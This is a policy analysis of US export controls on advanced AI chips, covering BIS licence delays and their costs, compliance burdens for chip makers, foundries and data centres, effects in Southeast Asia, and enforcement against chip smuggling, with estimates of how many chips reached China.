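The high approval rate under Biden is also weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than it looks. In fiscal 2023 BIS approved 85% of applications, returned 13% without action and denied 2%. *BIS Best Data Practices*, a guide from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, explains that companies rarely spend money on applications they expect to be denied. The 2025 report omits the approval and denial rates given in earlier reports, so outsiders can't check whether longer reviews led to more refusals.

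The longer reviews could still have made the country safer if officials had used the time to catch bad buyers, but the H200 records don't suggest that they did. Nvidia's applications named installers whose offices reporters later found empty.

### New applications from the November rule

The November 2026 rule will add to the queue because it newly requires licences for many sales to six countries, including the United Arab Emirates, and to data centres with many Chinese customers. Holland & Knight says that factories and packaging companies also need licences to transfer some advanced chips for designers that lack approved or authorised status. Chip designers with headquarters in Israel can't get authorised status, so they face immediate disruption unless the government has already approved them.

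If BIS keeps processing applications at its 2025 rate, every additional 1,000 will make the applicants behind them wait about 12 days longer.

Data centres facing the 17 February 2027 deadline may not get a licence decision in time. An operator that applied on 19 November would get one on 20 January if the review took 62 days, and on 17 June if it took the 210 days that firms selling to China reported to CSIS.

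### The cost of delaying 1,000 chips

Suppose a server maker has built 125 servers with eight H200s each and is waiting for permission to ship them. By the end of October 2026, a server like this was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times its price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Scarcity had pushed up that price in an unofficial market, so the earlier price of about $300,000 is a more cautious basis for valuing the order. At that price, the 125 servers are worth $37.5 million.

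A simple formula for the cost of the wait is:

delay cost = order value × (financing rate + yearly loss of value) × days ÷ 365

The table uses illustrative rates of 10% a year for financing and 30% a year for loss of value. The financing rate is what the server maker pays to borrow the money tied up in the order, and the H200 loses value as newer chips make it less attractive.

| Wait | Where the figure comes from | Cost | Share of order value |
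|---|---|---|---|
| 38 days | BIS average, fiscal 2023 | $1.6 million | 4.2% |
| 62 days | BIS average, 2025 | $2.5 million | 6.8% |
| 90 days | Statutory limit | $3.7 million | 9.9% |
| 210 days | CSIS median, firms selling to China | $8.6 million | 23.0% |

The cost depends heavily on how fast the servers lose value. If they kept their price, a 62-day wait would cost only $0.6 million in financing. If they lost half their value each year, the same wait would cost $3.8 million.

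In the earlier example, there are 99 harmless orders for each risky one, and officials stop half of the risky orders. If every order were for 1,000 H200s and took 62 days to review, these costs would make reviewing them all worthwhile only if one diverted order did more than about $500 million of harm. At 38 days, the figure would be about $310 million. Faster reviews therefore make licensing easier to justify, so people who favour strict controls have reason to want them.

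The formula can also overstate the cost. An exporter that applies while its servers are still under construction loses little or nothing until they are ready. In a shortage, a chip maker can sell the same chips to another customer. H200 prices in China tripled in a year, so a seller with stock there would have gained by waiting.

The formula leaves out the buyer's losses. A cloud company with an empty data centre still pays rent and may owe its customers computing power. CSIS found that 42% of its respondents had paid to store delayed goods and 12% had paid late penalties.

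For licensed trade as a whole, the financing cost is fairly small. American companies exported $8.5 billion under BIS licences in fiscal 2023, about 0.4% of all US exports. The average wait grew by 24 days between 2023 and 2025, and financing that amount at 10% for the extra days would cost about $56 million a year. Several companies in the US-China Business Council's survey each claimed losses of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. If they are right, most of the cost of waiting comes from lost orders.

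### Customers who go elsewhere

Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, explained the risk during the first licensing freeze. He said that most American goods have foreign equivalents, and that buyers often "just want their widget" and don't mind where it comes from (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review*, 2025).

In the CSIS survey, 54% of firms said they had lost business because of licensing delays, and 88% said foreign competitors made comparable products. Most of those who knew about foreign licensing said allied governments decided licence applications within 60 days. In the US-China Business Council's survey, 73% reported losing sales to Chinese competitors and 55% to other foreign competitors.

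The council's percentages for lost sales, financial losses and foreign alternatives may come from as few as 11 companies. They include 9%, 36%, 55%, 73% and 82%, and all of them match whole numbers of companies out of 11, so 73% would be eight companies. Neither survey independently verified the losses, and customers may have left because of price or politics as well as delay.

AI chips also have fewer substitutes than most licensed goods. The Emirates waited five months for their first licences in 2025 and still wanted Nvidia's chips. Huawei is the main alternative in China, but it makes far fewer chips than its American competitors, and CNA reports that Chinese products can't yet match some of the H200's capabilities. Chinese customers have not given up on American suppliers. Those who couldn't get enough H200s paid three times as much for them on the unofficial market, and ByteDance, Alibaba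 and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that complies with export rules, with a combined list price of over $35 billion.

Beijing's own restrictions make the effect of American licensing hard to isolate. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China issues import licences for the H200 case by case, and that most of the chips each large company may buy under its American licence must stay outside the mainland. CNA reports that Beijing may let in fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. By May, BIS had approved more than four times that number of H200s and similar AMD chips.

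By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to CNA. Faster US licensing would not have shortened that wait.

The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, before it stopped shipping them. At the year-earlier server price, $2.4 billion would buy only about 64,000 H200s. Nvidia may have recorded other sales in earlier quarters, it may still have owned much of the stock, or the 600,000 figure may be too high.

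American delays may still have mattered earlier in the year. Nvidia had hoped to ship H200s by mid-February, but no approved buyer had received one by May. If Beijing was more willing to accept the chips in February than in the summer, the slow American process permanently lost Nvidia sales. But Beijing had already discouraged companies from buying the weaker H20 in 2025, so it might have blocked an early shipment too.

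### Data that could settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement about waiting times persists because BIS publishes a single average. According to a summary by CongressDocket, a House bill, H.R. 8289, would require BIS to report average and median times by country, type of product and type of export, and to list applications pending for 90 days or more with the reasons for the delay. The bill would also require GAO to audit the review process.

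A median would show how long a typical applicant waits, and a breakdown by product would separate chips from rifles. BIS could publish these figures without revealing individual applications, which the law normally keeps confidential, and it produced a simpler breakdown in 2002.

Comparing the number of applications received with the number processed would show whether the backlog was growing. Warren asked for both numbers in her July letter. She also asked whether Kessler reviews licences personally and whether the committees that settle disputes still meet regularly. Dates for each stage would help even more. If a chip application cleared every department by day 40 and BIS issued the licence on day 200, staff shortages in the departments could not explain the wait after day 40.

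Better licensing data would still miss companies that never apply. Several firms told CSIS they had stopped pursuing some sales because the licensing process was too unpredictable. To count those sales, researchers would have to survey foreign buyers, chosen regardless of whether they got American chips, about what they bought and why.

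## What compliance costs exporters and data centres

Waiting is probably the biggest cost of licensing a large order, but compliance also takes companies a lot of work. They must establish what a chip can do, who is buying it and who owns the buyer. Since November 2026 they have often had to ask who the buyer's customers are as well. Chip makers, foundries, packaging companies and data centres share this work unevenly, and official estimates include little of it.

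### Seventeen minutes for an application

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, federal agencies estimate how long the public will spend on their forms. For the January 2026 rule on H200s, BIS expected 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply under case-by-case review than under a presumption of denial. It estimated the extra work at 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application. The same document gives an estimate of 29.7 minutes per form, or 49.5 hours for 100 forms, with no explanation for the difference.

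Both figures are implausibly low. An applicant has to give five performance figures for the chip, the number of units that American customers have received, evidence about supply and foundry capacity, and an account of the buyer's security and customer checks. In 1998 the bureau allowed 52.5 minutes, three times as long, for a notice about a single computer sale, even though exporters had far less to prove.

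BIS's estimates for other tasks range from less than a minute to several weeks. In *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), BIS expected 20 more approved chip designers, requiring 385 hours, and 75 more requests for advice, requiring 38 hours. The longest estimate, in BIS's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), is for submissions on "foreign availability", in which a company argues that a control is pointless because buyers can get comparable goods abroad.

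| Task | BIS's estimate | What the company may have to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Apply for a licence | 29.7 minutes | Trace the buyer's owners and gather certifications |
| Report under a licence | 10 minutes | Track deliveries and arrange laboratory tests |
| Use a licence exception | 5 minutes | Check that the buyer and the use qualify |
| File an export declaration | 3 minutes | Classify the product |
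| Keep records for five years | Less than 1 minute | Set up a system for storing and searching them |
| Ask BIS for advice | About 30 minutes | Work out the legal question, often with a lawyer |
| Apply to become an approved chip designer | About 19 hours | Assemble evidence for a government committee |
| Argue foreign availability | 255 hours | Collect evidence about foreign suppliers |

Judging by the 255 hours, BIS can count the work of building a case when it wants to. The 29.7 minutes is an average that includes many simple applications, but it would still rise if BIS counted complicated chip applications in full. If each of the 100 new chip applications took 200 hours, the average across the roughly 30,500 applications that BIS processed in 2025 would rise by 39 minutes, to more than double the official figure.

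The Act's definition of burden includes time that companies spend searching for information, but leaves out work they would do anyway. BIS could reasonably exclude basic customer screening on the grounds that careful sellers already do it. But few companies would otherwise ask a customer for a list of its own customers or certify that a sale won't use up foundry capacity.

The estimates also include little information about financial costs. In a Federal Register notice, BIS estimated that companies spend 8,945 hours a year on letters explaining technology exports, at an annual cost to the public of zero. That figure presumably covers only out-of-pocket spending, since at $100 an hour the staff time would cost nearly $900,000. H200 applicants also have substantial out-of-pocket costs, because they have to pay a laboratory and usually want legal advice.

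BIS prepared no analysis of what the January rule would cost small firms. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires one only when an agency has to publish a proposal for comment first, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from doing that.

### What chip sellers have to find out

A California server maker that wants to sell 100 H200s to a Malaysian-owned cloud company in Johor first has to identify the buyer's ultimate parent. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that some companies had doubted whether the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese subsidiaries abroad still applied after the AI Diffusion Rule collapsed. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, so a Johor address alone doesn't show whether the requirement applies.

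The November rule on remote access requires the seller to ask who the data centre's customers are. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the seller should collect the data centre's customer screening records and be able to give them to BIS. The records have to cover indirect owners as well as headquarters, so that Chinese companies can't avoid the rule by spinning off a subsidiary.

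The cloud company may object to handing over these records, because its customer list is commercially valuable and the server maker probably also supplies its competitors. If the cloud company buys from three suppliers, all three will ask for the records. An independent auditor could check the list once and give each supplier a certificate, if BIS accepted such certificates.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has suspended until 10 January 2027 a rule that extends its blacklists to companies at least half owned by listed firms (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). If BIS lets the suspension end, sellers will need to know about large shareholders as well as parent companies. One thorough investigation could identify both, but a private company's owners may not appear in any public register.

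Old contracts add to the work. According to the National Law Review article, BIS now interprets its 2023 rule as having already restricted renting chips to Chinese companies in some cases. Even sellers that disagree have reason to review three years of sales for any that BIS might question. Estimates of time per form would not include this review.

### How a foundry learns what it is making

After a foundry makes the pieces of silicon for a chip, a packaging company joins them, sometimes with memory, into a product. The foundry and the packager have to know whether that product is an AI accelerator that needs a licence. They seem well placed to find out, since the foundry holds the design file.

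Foundries often can't tell whether a customer's chip exceeds the performance limits, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025). A contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design, and even with permission it is hard to work out a chip's performance from the design file. The customer can also have one company make modest pieces of silicon and another combine them into a powerful product. BIS had previously told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits.

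BIS therefore stopped relying on the customer's description. Since January 2025, foundries and packagers have had to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS acknowledged that this could catch a substantial number of low-risk transactions, so it provided three ways out:

- BIS can put the designer on a list of approved companies.
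- The designer can qualify as "authorised" if it is based in Taiwan or certain allied countries, has no parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and gives the foundry information to pass on to BIS.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved can help verify the chip's transistor count.

The presumption moves much of the cost from companies that want to hide what a chip can do to every designer that has nothing to hide. Even a firm making a processor for network equipment has to establish its credentials. In return, the foundry no longer has to judge a customer's claims about performance, because it knows which manufacturing process it used and can ask the packager how many transistors the product contains.

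BIS originally set 13 April 2026 as the date after which designers would have to apply for approval to keep their authorised status. In April it moved the date to 31 December, partly to give itself more time to process applications. After that, an application protects a designer's status for only 180 days, so a firm that applied on the last day would keep it until 29 June 2027. If BIS took 201 days to decide, its average for classification requests in fiscal 2023, the firm would lose its status three weeks before the decision.

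Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule left foundries and packagers with fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or its parent is based. A start-up in Israel, which can't become authorised, could finish a design that a foundry isn't free to ship. Large American designers can ask for approval once and use it for all their products.

### Landlords who can't see the computers

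A data-centre operator's compliance work depends on what it rents out. A cloud company owns the chips, gives each customer an account and knows how many chips that customer uses. A colocation operator rents out floor space, electricity and cooling, and its tenants bring their own servers. The operator can measure a tenant's power use but usually can't see what the servers are computing or for whom.

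Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, said that colocation operators "may have limited visibility over the ultimate users" and that confidentiality agreements bind most operators, according to The Jakarta Post. In one example of colocation, Malaysia's investment ministry described Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, as a data-centre tenant that imported its own servers and AI chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026).

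A landlord can instead set conditions in its leases. It could require tenants to disclose how much computing power they provide to Chinese companies and to accept audits, and it could end the lease if a tenant lied. The Port Klang Free Zone, a trade zone near Kuala Lumpur, had already offered Speedmatrix a plot of land under a lease that would have prohibited exporting chips without official approval. The offer lapsed in early November after Speedmatrix failed to sign.

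Even with these conditions, the landlord still depends on what the tenant tells it. They would be more useful against a tenant that breaks the rules openly than against one that rents through a front company. They also take time to agree, because a tenant doesn't have to accept new terms mid-lease.

The licence threshold is low enough to affect fairly small sites. According to the National Law Review article, five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 72 chips each, exceed it. At roughly 120 kilowatts a rack, they would draw about 0.6 megawatts. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, so a company too small to attract much attention then could now need a licence because of one Chinese customer.

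### Why small companies pay more

Much of the compliance work takes about as long for a small order as for a large one. Suppose a simple licence application costs $4,000 in staff time and advice, and an application to sell H200s to China costs $40,000. These figures are illustrative, since nobody publishes real ones. An eight-chip server cost $300,000 in China before the recent shortage.

| Order | Value | Simple application | Application for China |
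|---|---|---|---|
| 1 server | $300,000 | 1.3% of the value | 13% |
| 10 servers | $3 million | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| 125 servers | $37.5 million | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The cost of waiting, by contrast, grows with the value of the order. Under the assumptions used earlier, a 62-day wait costs 6.8% of the value of any of these orders. For a large order, this is far more than the cost of the paperwork. A seller of one server to China would lose more on the paperwork than on the wait, and might well refuse the customer.

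Data centres have yearly costs too. A start-up that rents out 512 H200s at $2 an hour and keeps them busy 70% of the time earns about $6.3 million a year. If it spent $250,000 on a compliance officer and access to ownership records, that would be 4% of its revenue. A company with a hundred times as many chips might need ten such officers and would spend 0.4%. But the larger company also has to check whether its sites count as linked when it adds up the computing power it sells to Chinese customers.

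Large American cloud companies and small American start-ups are also exempt from the destination licence that other buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need. Large Malaysian and Singaporean operators are not exempt. The rule therefore gives American companies an advantage over local ones of the same size, on top of the advantage big companies have over small ones.

### First effects in Southeast Asia

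DBS, a Singaporean bank, estimates that the five countries have about 5.5 gigawatts of operating data-centre capacity, or 7 to 9% of the world's total (The Business Times, *‘Chilling effect’*). By early December the rule had been in force for just over two weeks, so most claims about its effects were forecasts.

| Country | What had happened | What analysts expected |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | The government told operators not to serve Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List | Strong demand, but more of it from American customers |
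| Singapore | Digital Realty was still choosing tenants for a new 50-megawatt site and said it would be more selective | Possible deferral of two planned rounds of building |
| Thailand | The United States had blacklisted at least one Megaspeed affiliate there | Slower demand for colocation from Chinese companies |

The clearest effects so far come from the blacklisting rather than the licensing rule. Malaysia's investment ministry arranged for operators to be notified that they shouldn't host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. An operator can comply by searching its records for seven names, whereas the licensing rule requires it to investigate all its customers.

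Malaysia has the most to lose, with data centres and cloud computing bringing in 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, 35% of the national total. These approvals came before the rule, so they show how much is at stake but not how investors responded. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Malaysia, told Mustaffa that "capital has not fled the market" but that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding.

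It is unclear how many projects rely on Chinese customers. About 30% of the 8.4 gigawatts in Malaysian data-centre power agreements signed by June was linked to American companies, and the remaining users were harder to identify. A former project manager based in Shanghai predicted that up to half of the capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He said operators had reserved more electricity than they were sure to need, because locking in the price could be worth more than the penalty for not using it. Some of that capacity might therefore have gone unused even without any American rule, so later cancellations won't all be a result of the licensing.

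Several analysts expect a smaller effect. Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, thinks American cloud companies facing obstacles to building at home will fill some of the gap. RHB, another bank, expects chip orders for data centres already under construction to stay largely intact for six to 12 months. These forecasts mostly concern builders, whose main clients are American, so a local cloud company with Chinese tenants can take little reassurance from them.

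Forecasts for Singapore conflict more directly. The brokerage CGS International warned that the country's next wave of data centres "could be deferred", but Digital Realty reported that it had to choose among the many companies wanting space. Digital Realty may favour tenants that can import chips more easily. Keppel, another operator, expects little impact because American cloud companies have already taken most of its Singapore capacity. Both operators have an interest in sounding confident, but their statements suggest that the shift towards American tenants began before November and that the new rule is likely to reinforce it.

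Singaporean chip suppliers could also lose business. CGS International expects slower orders to affect the earnings growth of suppliers such as AEM in fiscal 2027 and perhaps 2028. DBS expects only a limited effect on equipment makers, since the rule restricts chips, not the machines that make them.

### Malaysia's disclosure law

On 12 November, four days before BIS released its rule, Malaysia's investment minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government would legally require data centre operators to report their identity, the location of their facilities, their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. Johari later limited the GPU reporting to chips under US export controls, and said the ministry would also collect information about customers.

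Malaysia has had a Strategic Trade Act since 2010, and in July 2025 the ministry added requirements for exporting or trans-shipping high-performance AI chips of American origin. The disclosure law would add information about chips that stay in Malaysia. A separate, general bill on data centres should reach Parliament in 2027 if the government approves it.

In late November the ministry had no details from operators about their customers in China. It hadn't issued an official notice about the American rule either, because it was still asking Washington for clarification. Operators with large Chinese customers had until 17 February to get an American licence, so they couldn't wait for their own government's instructions.

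The law will add a second set of reports, but it could lower costs if American officials accepted Malaysia's records as evidence, because an operator could then assemble its information once for both governments. Royce Tan suggests starting with a secure reporting system that protects commercial secrets. That would matter a great deal to cloud companies that don't want a supplier to see their customer lists, though the Malaysian government would still have to check that their reports were accurate.

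### The price of keeping the market open

Supporters of the rules can point out that compliance costs little compared with the value of the chips. By May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 chips for China, worth about $33 billion at $37,500 each, the price per chip in an eight-chip server. Even if each of the 21 applications had cost $1 million in staff time, lawyers and laboratory tests, the total would have been $21 million, or 0.06% of the chips' value.

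The conditions on sales to China should also be compared with the near-ban that applied before January. Nvidia would surely rather pay to comply and have a chance to sell than avoid the expense and sell nothing. The conditions gave the administration an answer to critics in Congress who wanted no sales at all.

That argument is weaker for Malaysia, where buyers could get the same chips without a destination licence until November, so local companies are paying to keep a market that was already open to them. Supporters would reply that it wouldn't have stayed open for long, given the Megaspeed investigation and pressure from Congress. They may be right, but the companies that pay for the checks are often not the ones that caused the suspicion, and a Malaysian landlord gets none of Nvidia's profit.

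Exporters and operators can submit figures on their compliance costs until 19 January 2027, when BIS stops taking comments on the November rule. The most useful comments would report the hours and money spent per order and the size of the company, because an average would hide the difference between Nvidia and a server dealer with ten employees. Companies that oppose the rule have a reason to exaggerate, so BIS would learn more from invoices and time sheets than from general complaints.

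Rental prices would be a better test, since they don't rely on what companies say about themselves. Malaysian-owned and American-owned data centres in Johor have similar access to land and power, but only the Malaysian ones need a destination licence for their chips. If compliance costs are small, the gap between the two groups' hourly prices for the same chip should stay about the same as before 19 November. If Malaysian operators raise their prices more, or stop adding chips while their American neighbours continue, the burden is larger than supporters suggest. Researchers would have to exclude operators that lost Chinese customers, because that loss could also lower their prices.

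## Whether officials can find diverted chips

Customer checks depend on honest answers, so officials also need ways to catch companies that lie. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The checks covered all the goods that BIS controls, and the bureau gave no separate figure for AI chips.

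Only 54 of the checks took place before a licence decision. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, so officials visited the buyer beforehand in fewer than 0.2% of cases. The other 1,786 checks came after shipment and equal about 6% of the year's applications. That figure overstates how many licensed buyers got a visit, because officials also check goods that needed no licence.

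A low inspection rate for all goods doesn't have to mean a low rate for chips. BIS had approved 21 applications to sell H200s and similar chips to China by May 2026, and 54 visits could have covered each of them twice. But reporters later found the offices of possible installers empty, which makes it doubtful that anyone made those checks.

### Twelve officers abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security's export control officers, who work from American embassies and consulates, made about 88% of the checks. In 2025 the bureau had 12 of these officers in ten cities, which its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* called "far too few". If the number stayed at 12 all year, each officer averaged about 135 visits, or more than two a week.

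The ten cities include Beijing, Hong Kong, Taipei and Singapore. None is in Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, four of the five countries that the November rule named as diversion risks. An officer in Singapore can reach a data centre in Johor by road, but BIS had nobody stationed in South America.

US investigators also have heavy caseloads. BIS had about 150 criminal investigators, and its field agents handled an average of 23 cases each. Agents who do similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations typically handle 6 to 10. BIS published these figures while asking for funding, so it had a reason to stress the workload.

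BIS spent $86 million of its 2024 budget on enforcement and asked for $192 million for 2026. It wanted 193 more agents and 18 more officers abroad. Congress raised the bureau's whole budget by 23%, or about $44 million, while BIS had requested an increase of $112 million. BIS can therefore hire investigators, but probably not enough to bring its caseload down to the FBI's level.

More officers would not help where the host government keeps them out, as China did for some computer inspections in 1998. Even friendly governments can track only part of a chip's route. In early 2025, after an inquiry that began with an anonymous tip, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and probably contained Nvidia chips. Its law minister, K Shanmugam, said that investigators had "no visibility beyond our borders" and had asked Malaysia and the United States for information,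 according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*.

### What a random sample could show

Officials don't have to inspect every chip to learn whether some are missing. Let f be the share of chips that aren't where they should be, and n the number of chips that inspectors pick at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − f of finding the chip in place, so the chance that all n checks do is (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

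chance = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips are missing, 299 checks give a 95% chance of detecting at least one missing chip. The number of checks needed rises quickly as diversion becomes rarer.

| Share of chips missing | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The total number of chips hardly affects how many checks are needed, as long as it is much larger than the sample. Inspectors would need 299 checks whether buyers held 100,000 chips or 5 million. Measuring the share of chips that are missing takes more checks than finding one missing chip, but is still feasible. If about 3% were missing, roughly 1,100 random checks would measure the share to within one percentage point.

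The same formula works well for a laboratory that tests chips before shipment, because the whole batch is in one place. It fails for chips already abroad, mainly because officials need a list of all the chips to draw a random sample, and no registry exists. Export records would not be enough even if they were accurate, because a chip that a smuggler buys in the United States and ships under a false description isn't recorded as a chip. Every chip in the records could be where it should be while others were in China.

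Results from past visits can't stand in for a random sample, because officials pick suspicious buyers, as they do with arms.

The formula also assumes that each chip is diverted independently, but smugglers divert whole orders. If 10 of 1,000 buyers are smugglers, inspectors who visit 20 buyers at random have only an 18% chance of visiting at least one smuggler. Counting more chips at each site doesn't raise that chance.

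Finally, inspectors have to notice that a chip is missing. If a dishonest owner can fool them half the time, the inspectors need 598 checks instead of 299. Location verification could help, since a chip's signed reply is harder to fake than a label.

### The main cases

The largest prosecution concerns servers from Super Micro, a California manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China without a licence. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of these servers went to China between late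 April and mid-May 2025.

The $2.5 billion covers all the servers the company allegedly bought, most of which prosecutors say reached China. The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw denies the charges, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. The manager was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

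The indictment gives reason to doubt inspections. The defendants allegedly deceived the manufacturer's auditors in August 2025 and tried to deceive a Commerce Department officer that December. The officer's visit may still have helped the prosecution, because the indictment accuses Sun of making false statements during it, and prosecutors may find a lie to an inspector easier to prove than where a server was sent.

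In a smaller case, a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. When the department announced the case that December, it had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. It also charged two other men, but those charges were still unproven.

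The total value of attempted exports can be much higher than the value of the chips that got through. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research institute Epoch AI, counts 1,776 H100s from Hao Global that are believed, based on the plea deal, to have reached China. At $30,000 each, they would be worth about $53 million, a third of the announced figure.

In October 2026 prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Lui allegedly told manufacturers that the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where they needed no licence at the time. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026)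 reports that his company received more than $176 million in 2024 from two Malaysian shipping firms as part of the alleged scheme. If the charges are right, much of the trade took place nearly two years before anyone was arrested.

### Seventeen months for Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the best-documented example of officials responding slowly, although nobody has announced charges against it. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises the timeline that the Commerce and Justice Departments published in November. Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list that month, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

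Commerce didn't add Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List until 17 months after the visit. They were the first additions to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times. Sen. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican who had proposed a bill to force a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days, complained after the listing that Commerce had yet to explain the delay.

BIS doesn't need to prove a crime before it lists a company. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion when it listed Megaspeed and six other companies, including Alibaba's Singapore unit, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba denies that it ever diverted restricted chips.

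Investigators sometimes delay a public listing to avoid alerting suspects who don't know they are being watched, but that reason is weak here because agents had already interviewed the company's chief executive. Nvidia's decision to stop selling made the delay less harmful, but it didn't bind other suppliers.

The evidence that Megaspeed's chips went missing comes from press reporting. Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The missing chips, roughly 50,000, could be in China, in storage, or at sites Nvidia didn't visit. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none were diverted.

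### How many chips get through

Estimates of total smuggling start from the court cases. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). At the middle estimate, smuggled chips would have made up about 10% of the computing power for training AI models that China acquired that year, within a range of 1% to 40%.

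Epoch AI's newer and larger estimate is that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a B200 counts as more than one. The estimate covers only hardware that entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI approached the number from two directions. On the export side, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced this total for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, and raised it for cases that nobody had discovered:

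total smuggled = known chips that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China and investigators detected 25% of all smuggling, the total would be 600,000. It would be 1.5 million if they detected 10%, and about 190,000 if they detected 80%. Epoch AI used a middle value of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, partly because research on tax evasion and corporate fraud found detection rates of about a quarter and a third. Nobody knows whether chip smugglers get caught about as often as tax evaders, and the assumed detection rate accounts for much of the range in the estimated total.

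On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold. Reporters for two American newspapers each found about 70 to 100 dealers in 2024. Sales per dealer are much less certain, and the model uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The middle estimate was 530,000 from the export method and 700,000 from the dealer method.

| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate | Range |
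|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled its dealer calculation on the CNAS method. An error in CNAS's assumptions about dealers would therefore affect all three.

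Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal in China, so an importer there has less reason to hide them than an exporter in Malaysia. At $300,000 per eight-chip server, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 85,000 chips.

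That gap could also have innocent causes. Customs agencies often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are shipped. Servers assembled in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong might therefore appear as Malaysian goods in Chinese records and as exports to Hong Kong in Malaysian ones. Some of the servers may not have contained controlled chips.

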